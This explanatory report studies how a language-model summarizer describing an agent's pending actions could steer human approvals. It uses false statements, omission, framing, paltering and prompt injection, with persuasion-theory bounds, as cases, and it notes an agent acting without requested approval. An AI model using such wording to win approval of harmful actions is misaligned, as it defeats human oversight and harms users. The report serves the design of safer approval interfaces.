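# Whether an advisory summarizer can steer human approvals of agent actions

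## What the summarizer controls and how its influence is measured

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, works with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. Agents write code, send email, make payments and reorganize files. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents ask a person for permission before a consequential step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15.

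A person asked to approve an agent's action often reads a description written by a language model, either alongside the technical request or instead of it. This summarizer may be unable to choose, alter or carry out the action. How much it can still influence the decision depends on what else the approver sees, and experiments can measure that influence.

### The parts of an approval system

Agents act through tool calls. A tool is a function that the application offers to the model, such as one that runs a terminal command, and a tool call is a structured request to use it. With the tool described in Anthropic's *bash tool*, the model fills in the input fields, chiefly the command, and the application runs it. A check can happen between these two steps. In Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers, the agent pauses, the application receives the tool's name and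 inputs and can show them to the user, and nothing runs until an answer comes back. The approval prompt is the screen where the user can allow the call, deny it, or change its inputs before allowing it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a shared drive and to delete only files that have a backup. The agent proposes to delete 300 files, 12 of which have no backup. The pending action is the exact deletion call, with its list of 300 file paths. The policy is the part of the system that chose those paths. The summarizer is a language model that describes the deletion to the approver, who allows or refuses it. The summarizer cannot add files to the list or remove them.

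Real products often give two of these roles to one model. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks to run a terminal command, the model that chose the command also writes a short description of it. In one example from Anthropic's documentation, the description "Run the test suite" appears beside the command `npm test`. *Added model summary and risk assessment for commands that violate sandbox policy* (Traut, 2025) describes a separate summarizer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When the agent's restricted environment blocked a command, the summarizer asked the model, in a fresh conversation, to summarize the command and rate its risk as low, medium or high. The fresh conversation kept the agent's earlier context from influencing the answer. OpenAI removed the experiment in December 2025 after a lukewarm reception in internal testing.

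The approver can be a model instead of a person. Codex can send approval requests to a second model, which decides only about actions that would otherwise have waited for a human. OpenAI calls this option "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Users may not always know which kind of approver is making the decision. When Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's Claude chatbot with a permission set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking them.

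In both companies' systems, the agent receives notice when the approver denies a call and may then look for another way to do the task. A summarizer whose wording leads to refusals could therefore also indirectly influence which actions the agent proposes later.

### Three ways to display a pending action

The summarizer has the most control when the approver sees only the summary. For the deletion, the prompt might read "Delete old files to free space on the shared drive", above two buttons. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, call this a narrated card. They point out that sending the card to the user's phone does not solve the problem. The agent cannot reach the click there, but it still supplies the text, so the user approves a description without seeing the call.

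Claude Code's prompt puts the summary beside the actual call, so the summary's influence depends on whether the approver compares the two and can make sense of the call. Wang and colleagues judge that technical users can decide from raw command text but that other people typically can't. Even a technical user may not read 300 file paths. The same tool call supplies both the command and the description, and the application's developer chooses what to display and could show the description alone.

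With a trusted card, the summarizer no longer writes the factual part of the prompt. Code that the agent cannot influence generates the card from the tool call itself. Kodathala and colleagues also require that two different actions never produce the same card. Their design allows the agent's own explanation, but only in a box that the card labels as untrusted, so the approver could still read a summarizer's text there.

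In the deletion example, the call contains 300 paths, and nothing in a path shows whether the file has a backup. Even a card that reproduced the call perfectly would leave out the most important fact. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) distinguish violations that are visible in the call and its arguments, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, from those that become visible only when someone relates the call to earlier events. For the second kind, trusted code has to check information outside the call, in this case the backup records, and state what it finds. Hossain and colleagues build a display along these lines and warn that its statement of consequences is itself "a new point of trust". If the backup records are out of date, the card will mislead the reader just as a bad summary would.

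### Four paraphrases of one deletion

Each of these texts describes the same call, and each could move the decision by a different route.

| Device | Text the approver reads |
|---|---|
| False statement | "Delete 300 old files. All of them have backups." |
| Omission | "Delete 300 old files to free space on the shared drive." |
| Framing | "Delete 300 old files; 96% are backed up." Or: "Delete 300 old files; 4% have no backup." |
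| Confident recommendation | "Delete 300 old files, 12 of them without a backup. This is routine cleanup and safe to approve." |

The false statement is the easiest to refute because the backup records contradict it. A fact-checker would find no error in the omission, so an approver would have to think to ask about backups.

The two framings describe the same fact, since 288 of 300 is 96% and 12 of 300 is 4%. A careful reader can tell from either version that the deletion breaks the user's instruction. Any difference in approvals between them is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. The confident recommendation includes all the facts about the backups but adds a verdict, which an approver in a hurry may adopt without weighing the 12 files.

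Better displays remove some of the four more effectively than others. A trusted card that reports "12 files without backup" contradicts the false statement and supplies what the omission leaves out. It does not contradict "96% are backed up" or "safe to approve", and both could appear in the agent's box next to an accurate card. A summarizer without bad aims could still produce any of the four through ordinary error, a habit from training, or prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction.

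### The steering effect

To put a number on the summarizer's influence, an experimenter holds the pending action fixed and varies only the wording. The steering effect is the resulting difference in approval rates:

$$\text{steering effect} = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{action}, \text{wording A}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{action}, \text{wording B})$$

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people are randomly split into two equal groups. Of the 100 who read "96% are backed up", 80 approve the deletion, compared with 65 of the 100 who read "4% have no backup", so the steering effect is 15 percentage points. A person who has read one version cannot judge the other afresh, so the experiment has to compare similar groups, which is why it assigns people at random.

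A summarizer's influence is always measured as the difference in approval rates between two wordings, since no wording is neutral. Comparing a lie with a full disclosure will show a larger effect than comparing two honest phrasings. The starting approval rate also limits how much a summary can raise approvals. If users already approve 95% of requests, a summary can add at most 5 percentage points, though an alarming one could subtract many more.

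### Sensitivity and criterion

A steering effect on one action shows that the wording changed decisions, but telling whether it made them better or worse takes two measures. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that approvers allow, and the legitimate approval rate is the share they allow of harmless requests that the user wants. Hossain and colleagues report both because a display can lower the unsafe rate simply by making people reject everything, which would leave the agent useless.

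Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns the pair of rates into two more informative quantities. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well approvers tell bad actions from good ones. The criterion, *c*, measures their general readiness to approve, whatever the action:

$$d' = z(\text{legitimate approval rate}) - z(\text{unsafe approval rate})$$

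$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{legitimate approval rate}) + z(\text{unsafe approval rate})\,]$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of zero means that approvers allow bad and good actions equally often. A negative *c* means that approvers lean toward approving, and a positive *c* means that they lean toward refusing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same convention in applying the formulas to language models deciding whether to act.

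This example uses 200 deletion requests of 300 files each. In half of the requests, every file has a backup. Each of the others includes 12 files without a backup, against the user's instruction. The figures below are invented to show how the measures work.

| What approvers see | Legitimate approved | Unsafe approved | Correct decisions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary beside the file list | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
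| The same, with "Warning: permanent deletion" on every request | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| The same, with the number of files lacking a backup | 95% | 36% | 79.5% | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| Summary only, with backups never mentioned | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | −1.28 |

The blanket warning cuts unsafe approvals from 50% to 10%, but it also cuts legitimate approvals by 40 points. Approvers become warier but no better at spotting bad requests, and the share of correct decisions stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) objects to judging interfaces by accuracy or by agreement with the AI because neither shows whether a design has shifted the user's threshold for accepting evidence, as the warning does here. Stating the number of unprotected files instead raises legitimate approvals a little and lowers unsafe ones, so *d′* increases.

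The last row follows from logic alone. If approvers see only the summary, and it describes a safe deletion and an unsafe one in the same words, they cannot tell them apart, so the two rates must be equal except for chance differences. A summarizer can thus reduce sensitivity to zero by omission, without persuading anyone.

Real displays can change both sensitivity and the criterion at once. Hossain and colleagues had one group of 20 volunteers judge requests from a short description and another group judge them with the exact arguments added. The first group approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones, while the second approved 43.3% and 90.0%. By the formulas above, sensitivity was about 1.26 in the first group and 1.45 in the second, and the criterion was about −0.75 and −0.56. The group that saw the arguments discriminated slightly better and was slightly more cautious,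 though with groups this small the differences could be due to chance.

An experiment on model approvers found a nearly pure change of criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same while the accompanying account of how the assistant had checked its work grew more elaborate. When the evidence did not identify which restaurant each review described, acceptance of correct recommendations fell from 61% with no account to 40% with the most elaborate one. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations throughout. Accuracy dropped from 0.80 to 0.70, *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, and *c*, in the convention used here, rose from 0.94 to 1.58. (Chen and colleagues count rejection as the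 positive answer, which reverses the sign.) Every account argued for the recommendation, so text that vouched for the work made these approvers more likely to reject it. Three of the five models produced most of the shift. Because detection was so close to 100%, a few different judgments would change *d′* noticeably, so its apparent steadiness is less certain than the large fall in acceptances.

Rates of 0% and 100% also cause a problem, because *z* is infinite at both. The usual correction, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), is to add one half to the number of approvals and one to the number of requests, so 20 approvals out of 20 count as 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. Studies also differ in which cases they count. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept correct and incorrect AI advice, but only in cases where they at first disagreed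 with the AI. A *d′* from such a study is not directly comparable with one that covers every request.

A lenient criterion is not a fault in itself. The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Adapted to approvals, and with correct decisions counted as costing nothing, the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* becomes:

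$$\beta^{*} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{legitimate})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a wrong approval}}{\text{cost of a wrong refusal}}$$

An approver should allow a request only if the evidence on the screen is at least β* times as likely to accompany a legitimate request as a harmful one. If one request in 100 is harmful and a wrong approval is 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal, β* is about 0.5, and the approver can reasonably allow a request that looks mildly suspicious. If the 12 files are the only copies of a company's accounts and a wrong approval is 1,000 times as bad, β* rises to about 10. An approver who reads "routine cleanup" and keeps to the lower threshold is over-relying on the summary, which the same work defines as using a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

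## Theory: how far a message can move an approver

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how far one person can change another's decision by controlling only what the other learns. Their models have a sender, who knows the facts, and a receiver, who decides. In an approval system, the summarizer is the sender and the approver is the receiver. Most of the calculations below assume a summarizer that words its messages to win as many approvals as possible. Few real summarizers have that purpose, but the assumption gives an upper limit on how much wording can increase approvals, by design or by accident.

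### A rational approver

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a sender can gain even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows that the sender chose the information to influence her. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result in full. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and the conviction rate is 60% even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

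Now suppose that 40 of every 100 agent requests are harmful, and that the approver allows a request only if the chance of harm is 10% or less. That limit suits someone who counts a wrong approval as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. With no information, this approver refuses everything. Honest reports produce 60 approvals. To win more, the summarizer can attach the label "safe" to all 60 legitimate requests and to a fraction *q* of the harmful ones. The approver will act on the label as long as at most 10% of the requests that carry it are harmful:

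$$\frac{0.4q}{0.6 + 0.4q} \le 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \le \tfrac{1}{6}$$

At the limit, one in six harmful requests is approved, and the overall approval rate is 0.6/0.9, or 67%. In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful and the approver tolerates a risk *t* smaller than *p*, the approval rate can reach at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *t*). Slanted reports raise the approval rate by less than *t* compared with honest reports, so the increase is below 10 percentage points for an approver with a 10% tolerance. The prosecutor, by contrast, gained 30 points because the judge would convict at even odds of guilt.

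The limit comes from the rule of probability that a rational person's beliefs after reading a message must average out to the belief she started with. Here "safe" lowers the believed risk from 40% to 10% on two-thirds of requests, and "harmful" raises it to 100% on the remaining third, which averages to 40%. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) bases its evaluation of how well language models persuade on the same condition. The rule limits how often the summarizer can use the "safe" label, but on any single request the label determines the approver's decision. She allows a harmful deletion labelled "safe" and refuses the same deletion labelled "harmful", a steering effect of 100 points.

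The approver does no better by following this slanted summary than by refusing all 100 requests. Refusing them all would mean 60 wrong refusals, while following the summary means 6.7 wrong approvals. Each wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, so the total harm is the same.

An approver who takes the text at face value is much easier to move. The summarizer can call every request "safe" and get all 100 approved. Of the 40 points between honest reporting and universal approval, about 7 can be gained by slanting reports to a rational approver, and the other 33 depend on the approver's credulity. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than their model does, so the summarizer can get at most 67% of requests approved by a rational approver who knows how common harmful requests are.

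Skeptical approvers can protect credulous ones if everyone reads the same text. If the summarizer calls everything "safe", rational approvers who know this ignore the label and refuse. The moderate slant gets 67% approval from both groups, so calling everything "safe" increases overall approval only if more than two-thirds of approvers are credulous.

### When harmful requests are rare

If only 2 requests in 100 are harmful, the same approver allows everything by default, because 2% is below the 10% limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender cannot gain from persuasion when there is no information it would want to share. Honest summaries would reduce approvals from 100 to 98. A summarizer that favours approval therefore does best by leaving out anything relevant, for example by writing only "Run a maintenance command", and both harmful requests pass.

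A summarizer that favours refusal can raise an alarm about both harmful requests and 18 of the 98 legitimate ones. Exactly 10% of the flagged requests are then harmful, which leaves the approver indifferent between approving and refusing. The model assumes that an indifferent approver does what the sender prefers, so the approver refuses all 20 flagged requests and approvals fall from 100 to 80. When harm is rare, needless alarm can change a rational approver's decisions far more often than reassurance can.

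### A summarizer without a fixed rule

The 67% figure assumes that the summarizer's reporting rule is fixed in advance and that the approver knows the rule, a condition called commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a rating agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. A deployed summarizer is similar in that the same model with the same instructions describes every request, and its developer could measure how it describes harmful ones. But a model update or a prompt injection can change the rule without the approver's knowledge.

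*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses partial commitment, in which a report follows its announced rule with some probability and an interested party otherwise chooses the message. The reader cannot tell which has happened. In approvals, this could describe an honest summarizer that sometimes calls a harmful request "safe" because of a prompt injection. If 40% of requests are harmful, the "safe" label is believable only while injections succeed on at most one in six harmful requests. Above that rate, a rational approver refuses every request, so the attacker also gains nothing.

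The cheap-talk model in Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, has no commitment at all. The sender sees the facts first, then chooses a message that nobody can check and that has no direct effect on payoffs. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, points out that such messages carry no information when the sender always wants the same answer. If "safe" raised approvals, the summarizer would use it for every request, and the approver would learn nothing from it. A rational approver would then go by the base rate alone, refusing everything when 40% of requests are harmful and approving everything when 2% are. In the 40% case, losing commitment cuts the approval rate from 67% to zero.

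In Crawford and Sobel's main result, a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges get coarser as their interests diverge. Suppose that an agent's safety on each task is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The approver wants to set the agent's spending limit, on the same scale, equal to its safety, while the summarizer's wording favours a limit 0.1 higher. By the equations in Wolitzky's notes, only two informative messages are credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and they lead the approver to set limits of 0.15 and 0.65. When safety is exactly 0.3, the summarizer's preferred limit is 0.4, halfway between those two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. A third range becomes credible only if the gap in preferences falls below about 0.083. With a gap of 0.1, even a rating of low, medium or high, like the one in OpenAI's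 Codex experiment, would have more levels than the approver could trust.

A choice between options leaves more room for honesty than a yes-or-no prompt. Wolitzky describes a seller who cares only about making a sale and has two goods of unknown value. The seller can credibly say which one is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and also benefits the buyer. By the same logic, an approver could learn something from a summarizer that compares two ways of freeing disk space, even if its wording always favours approving one of them.

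Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, found that when some receivers believe messages literally, the sender exaggerates, which deceives the credulous receivers while sophisticated ones discount the exaggeration correctly. Sophisticated receivers can fully recover the truth only if the scale has no maximum, as with a stock price. On a scale with a maximum, exaggerated messages bunch near the top, and even sophisticated receivers cannot tell the best cases from the merely good ones. Safety claims have such a maximum, since nothing is safer than "completely safe".

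### Facts that can be checked, and silence

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and disclosure models at the other. In disclosure models, the sender can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who is limited in this way and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. The buyer assumes that any withheld fact is as bad as possible, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

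If all 300 files to be deleted have backups, the summarizer gains by saying so. Silence therefore implies that at least one file has none. If exactly one has none, the summarizer again gains by stating the number, because silence would suggest something worse. Repeating the argument for two files, then three, and so on shows that silence can only mean that none of the 300 files has a backup. An approver who reasoned this way would refuse "Delete 300 old files to free space on the shared drive", and the summarizer could no longer win approval by omitting how many files lack backups.

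The argument holds only if the approver knows that backups matter and that the summarizer has the backup records, and if the summary is long enough to include every relevant fact. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that each missing fact is no better than the least favourable one reported. An approver reading a two-line summary of a complicated action is in much the same position. If the summary gives three reassuring facts, the approver should not expect the omitted ones to be more reassuring than the least reassuring of the three.

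People often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders withheld unfavourable information and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. An approver who never learns which approved actions caused harm gets no such feedback.

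### Explaining evidence the approver already has

Even when a trusted card keeps the summarizer from controlling the facts, the summarizer may still be able to explain them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses this kind of influence. In its theory, the persuader offers an interpretation of data that the receiver already has, and the receiver adopts it if it makes the data look more likely than her own interpretation does.

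Suppose 40% of requests are harmful and the approver sees a genuine security warning. She believes such warnings accompany 80% of harmful requests and 20% of legitimate ones. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises her estimate of the risk from 40% to 73%. Given her beliefs, the overall chance of a warning is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%.

The summarizer now gives a different account, in which legitimate cleanups always trigger this warning but only one in six harmful requests does. Under this account, the chance of a warning is 67%. This explains the warning better than the approver's own account did, so she adopts it, and her estimate of the risk falls to 10%. She approves the request, although every fact on the screen is accurate.

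The better an account fits the warning, the less it can move beliefs. An account on which every request sets off the warning fits perfectly, but the warning then gives no information about risk, so the believed risk only returns to 40%. An account that lowers the believed risk to 10% can give the warning a probability of at most 67%. If the approver's own account already gave the warning a higher probability than that, the summarizer could not win her approval this way.

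Giving the receiver the true explanation does not always protect them. In the working-paper version, Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a wrong explanation often wins because it fits the data better. Competition between persuaders also favours explanations that fit too well and make the evidence seem uninformative, so adding a second summarizer could lead the approver to dismiss a real warning. They also find that a persuader with several receivers does better by sending each one a private, tailored message. A summarizer that wrote differently for each approver would remove the protection that credulous approvers get from reading the same message as skeptical ones.

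Interpretation can also help the receiver. Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide its effect into two parts: the benefit of replacing the receiver's own view with the true one, and the change caused by departing from the truth. An accurate explanation of an obscure terminal command provides the benefit without the distortion. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who supply interpretations before the evidence arrives, without knowing what the receiver will see. A notice during setup that permission warnings are usually harmless would be an example.

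### Framing as a change in the starting belief

In Bayesian persuasion, both sides start with the same belief about how common harm is. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, let the sender's language change the receiver's starting belief before any information about the particular case arrives. This language, which they call "framing", is the same for every case, so the nearest equivalent in an approval system is a standing line such as "Your assistant has some housekeeping to do".

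A small change in belief can have a large effect. Take the summarizer that calls one harmful request in six "safe". An approver who believes that 41% of requests are harmful finds the label slightly too weak and refuses everything. At 40%, she approves 67%. Dütting and colleagues give a similar courtroom example, in which the prosecutor recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent. A judge who thinks that 33% are guilty never convicts, but one who thinks that exactly one-third are guilty convicts about 66%. (Their text swaps guilty and innocent in describing the rule, but their results match this version.)

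They prove that such jumps are typical when the reporting rule stays fixed. If the summarizer can adapt its rule to the approver's belief, the effect is gradual. With a true harmful share of 40% and a tolerance of 10%, the best rules give these results:

| Share of requests the approver believes harmful | Approval rate | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 17% |
| 30% | 70% | 26% |
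| 20% | 78% | 44% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

An approver who starts from 20% still reasons correctly from that belief. She thinks 10% of the actions she approves are harmful, but 23% are.

Dütting and colleagues also had language models search for effective framings. In an advertising exercise for a fictional clothing brand, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly rewrote a slogan and product description, with feedback on the estimated effect and a penalty for unsound claims. Both improved on the starting text. GPT-5.2 supplied the estimates of what customers would believe, and its estimates for the starting text were close to the judgments of 55 people. The exercise is evidence that models can search for persuasive framings, but weaker evidence that the results would persuade anyone, because it did not measure purchases.

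### Whether to check at all

All of these models concern the final decision, but a summary can also change how carefully the approver looks. For a person who would otherwise approve, and whose check would reliably reveal harm, checking is worthwhile when:

$$\text{believed risk} \times \text{loss if harmful} > \text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose a harmful action would take 200 minutes to repair and checking takes half a minute. Checking then saves time on average only if the risk is above 0.25%. At a believed risk of 1%, the expected repair time is 2 minutes, so the person should check. If a summary lowers the believed risk to 0.1%, the expected repair time is 0.2 minutes, and skipping the check looks sensible.

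If the true risk is still 1%, the summary has done considerable damage. Of 1,000 requests, 10 are harmful. Checking all 1,000 takes 500 minutes and prevents 2,000 minutes of repairs. When the person stops checking, the overall approval rate rises only from 99% to 100%, but the unsafe approval rate rises from 0% to 100%. Measuring only overall approvals would show a steering effect of one percentage point.

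An approver's believed risk should fall from 1% to 0.1% only if the reassuring text is about a tenth as likely to accompany a harmful request as a legitimate one. If the summarizer describes every request as "routine cleanup", the believed risk should stay at 1%.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how often it catches harm. If looking through 300 file paths catches only one in five harmful deletions, then at a 1% risk, checking saves an expected 0.4 minutes but takes half a minute. The person can then reasonably skip it even without a reassuring summary. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which analyses when an AI agent should verify its stored memories, derives the related condition that verification is worthless if no possible result would change the decision. An approver who would refuse even after a clean result should therefore refuse without checking.

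Occasional checks do not by themselves restore skepticism. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) allows for a receiver who may learn the truth by fact-checking. If random checks reveal the truth about a quarter of requests, the credulous approver in the 40% example approves 90% of requests instead of 100%. She still approves three-quarters of the harmful ones, unless her findings make her distrust the summaries.

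Making checks easier can leave approvers less informed. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models a sender for whom providing information takes effort. When verification becomes easier, the sender provides less, and the receivers' extra checks do not make up for the loss. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how checking works, but a developer could plausibly shorten summaries in a similar way because users can open the details.

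*When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm the steps of an agent's work and, like the calculation above, counts only time. It suggests also counting money, risk and emotional burden, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions. It also warns that optimistic claims about an agent's benchmark scores can lead users to check less or not at all.

### Where real approvers depart from the models

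The rational approver knows the summarizer's reporting rule, which few real approvers could learn from experience. If a summarizer calls one harmful request in six "safe", an approver would need to see about 17 harmful requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. If 2% of requests are harmful, that means about 850 requests, and she would also have to find out afterwards which ones were harmful.

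The summarizer also does not know exactly how much risk an approver will accept. If a slanted summary leads a rational approver to estimate the risk at 10%, an approver whose limit is 9% will still refuse. Robertson finds the same weakness in the prosecutor's strategy when the judge is loss-averse, meaning that she weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. A prosecutor who underestimates her loss aversion cannot persuade her at all. Across a population of approvers with different limits, the sudden jumps in the models would become gradual changes.

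Approvers also depart from the rational model in two other ways. Framing experiments find that equivalent wordings can change people's choices, although a rational approver would treat them alike unless the choice of wording were itself a clue. Experiments on advice find that people sometimes follow a system when it is wrong. Both effects push approvers toward the credulous end of the range. Some approvers move the other way. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment, the model approvers became less credulous when the text vouching for a recommendation grew more elaborate.

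## Experiments on framing, emphasis and omission

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 people read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths: under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program, so the change in wording reduced support for it by 50 percentage points.

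McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, used a more realistic decision and included experts. They asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of every 100 surgery patients, 90 survived the operation and 34 were alive after five years. All 100 radiation patients survived the treatment, but 22 were alive after five. When the figures gave the number of survivors, 18% of respondents preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they gave the number of deaths, which makes the 10 deaths from surgery stand out. The effect was no smaller among the physicians.

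In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information Before and After Consuming the Product*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) asked people to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Those who saw the "75% lean" label rated the beef as leaner, less greasy and of higher quality.

### The size of the effect across studies

Later work confirmed the disease result but found a smaller effect. Kühberger (1998), in *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the same literature with a method that corrects for selective publication and estimated 0.52. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in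 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.60, roughly half the original.

The number of decisions an effect of this size changes depends on how people would have decided without it. The table converts the three estimates into percentage points using the same bell curve that underlies *d′*.

| Estimate | *d* | Gap when choices are near 50% | Drop from a 95% approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühberger (1998) | 0.31 | 12 points | 4 points |
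| Steiger and Kühberger (2018) | 0.52 | 21 points | 8 points |
| Klein and colleagues (2014) | 0.60 | 24 points | 10 points |

Wording can therefore change the most decisions where approvers are divided. The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues split almost evenly over unsafe requests but approved most legitimate ones. If framing affects approvals as it does decisions in these studies, it should change more decisions about harmful actions than about harmless ones.

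Psychologists disagree about whether the two versions of the disease problem state the same facts. "200 people are saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 are saved. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people read it that way and that the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) ran similar tests and still found an effect after removing the ambiguity. If Mandel is right, part of the classic effect comes from omission, and completing the description would remove that part.

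A choice of wording can also carry information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, showed that speakers are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. A listener who infers from "half empty" that the glass used to be full is reasoning sensibly. An approver might likewise infer from "4% have no backup" that 4% is unusually high. That could be a good guess if a human colleague wrote the phrase, but a language model may have used that wording by default.

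### The kind of framing in an approval summary

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three kinds of framing. The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The beef label is an example of attribute framing, which describes one feature of something in positive or negative terms. Goal framing describes what will happen if the reader acts or fails to act.

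Framing in an approval summary is usually closest to attribute framing, as in the beef label example. The approver judges one proposed action, and "96% are backed up" and "4% have no backup" are two ways to describe one of its features. A line such as "Approve now or the disk will be full tonight" would be goal framing. The pooled figures in the table come from studies of risky choices, so they are only a rough guide to approvals.

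Rating beef is also different from making a decision. A summary could make an action look slightly better without changing any approvals if nobody was close to refusing. There is some evidence that attribute wording changes choices too. Washington State University's *Positive framing steers shoppers to premium products* describes an experiment with two used electric cars, one with 80% of its battery capacity for $40,000 and one with 90% for $45,000. Shoppers were more likely to choose the higher-priced product when the message tied the price to more of something good rather than less of something bad.

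### Misleading with true statements

Some true statements mislead by prompting false assumptions. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied this as a distinct form of deception in *Artful Paltering*. They define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. In one illustration, a company's sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year. When asked about the outlook, the seller says that sales have grown consistently for ten years.

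Paltering differs from simple omission because the speaker supplies something in place of the missing fact. In the deletion example, "Delete 300 old files" omits the fact that 12 of the files have no backup. "Delete 300 old files. Last night's backup finished without errors" could be just as accurate, but it answers the question a careful approver would have asked, so the approver may stop looking. The second text is probably more dangerous, although Rogers and colleagues studied negotiations and did not test anything like an approval prompt.

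In their experiments, paltering was common, and many negotiators preferred it to outright lying. It tended to win them a better deal than honesty did, but it also made negotiations more likely to break down and damaged their reputations when the other side found out. Those who paltered pointed out that every statement was true, while their targets felt deceived, especially when they had asked a direct question and received a misleading answer.

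This disagreement matters for auditing a summarizer. An auditor who compares each sentence with the records is applying the palterer's standard, and would pass the line about last night's backup. To catch it, the auditor would have to ask readers what they now believe about the 12 files.

### How models change what they summarize

A summarizer can alter a text without being designed to do so. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often ordinary summaries differ in tone from their source. They had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases.

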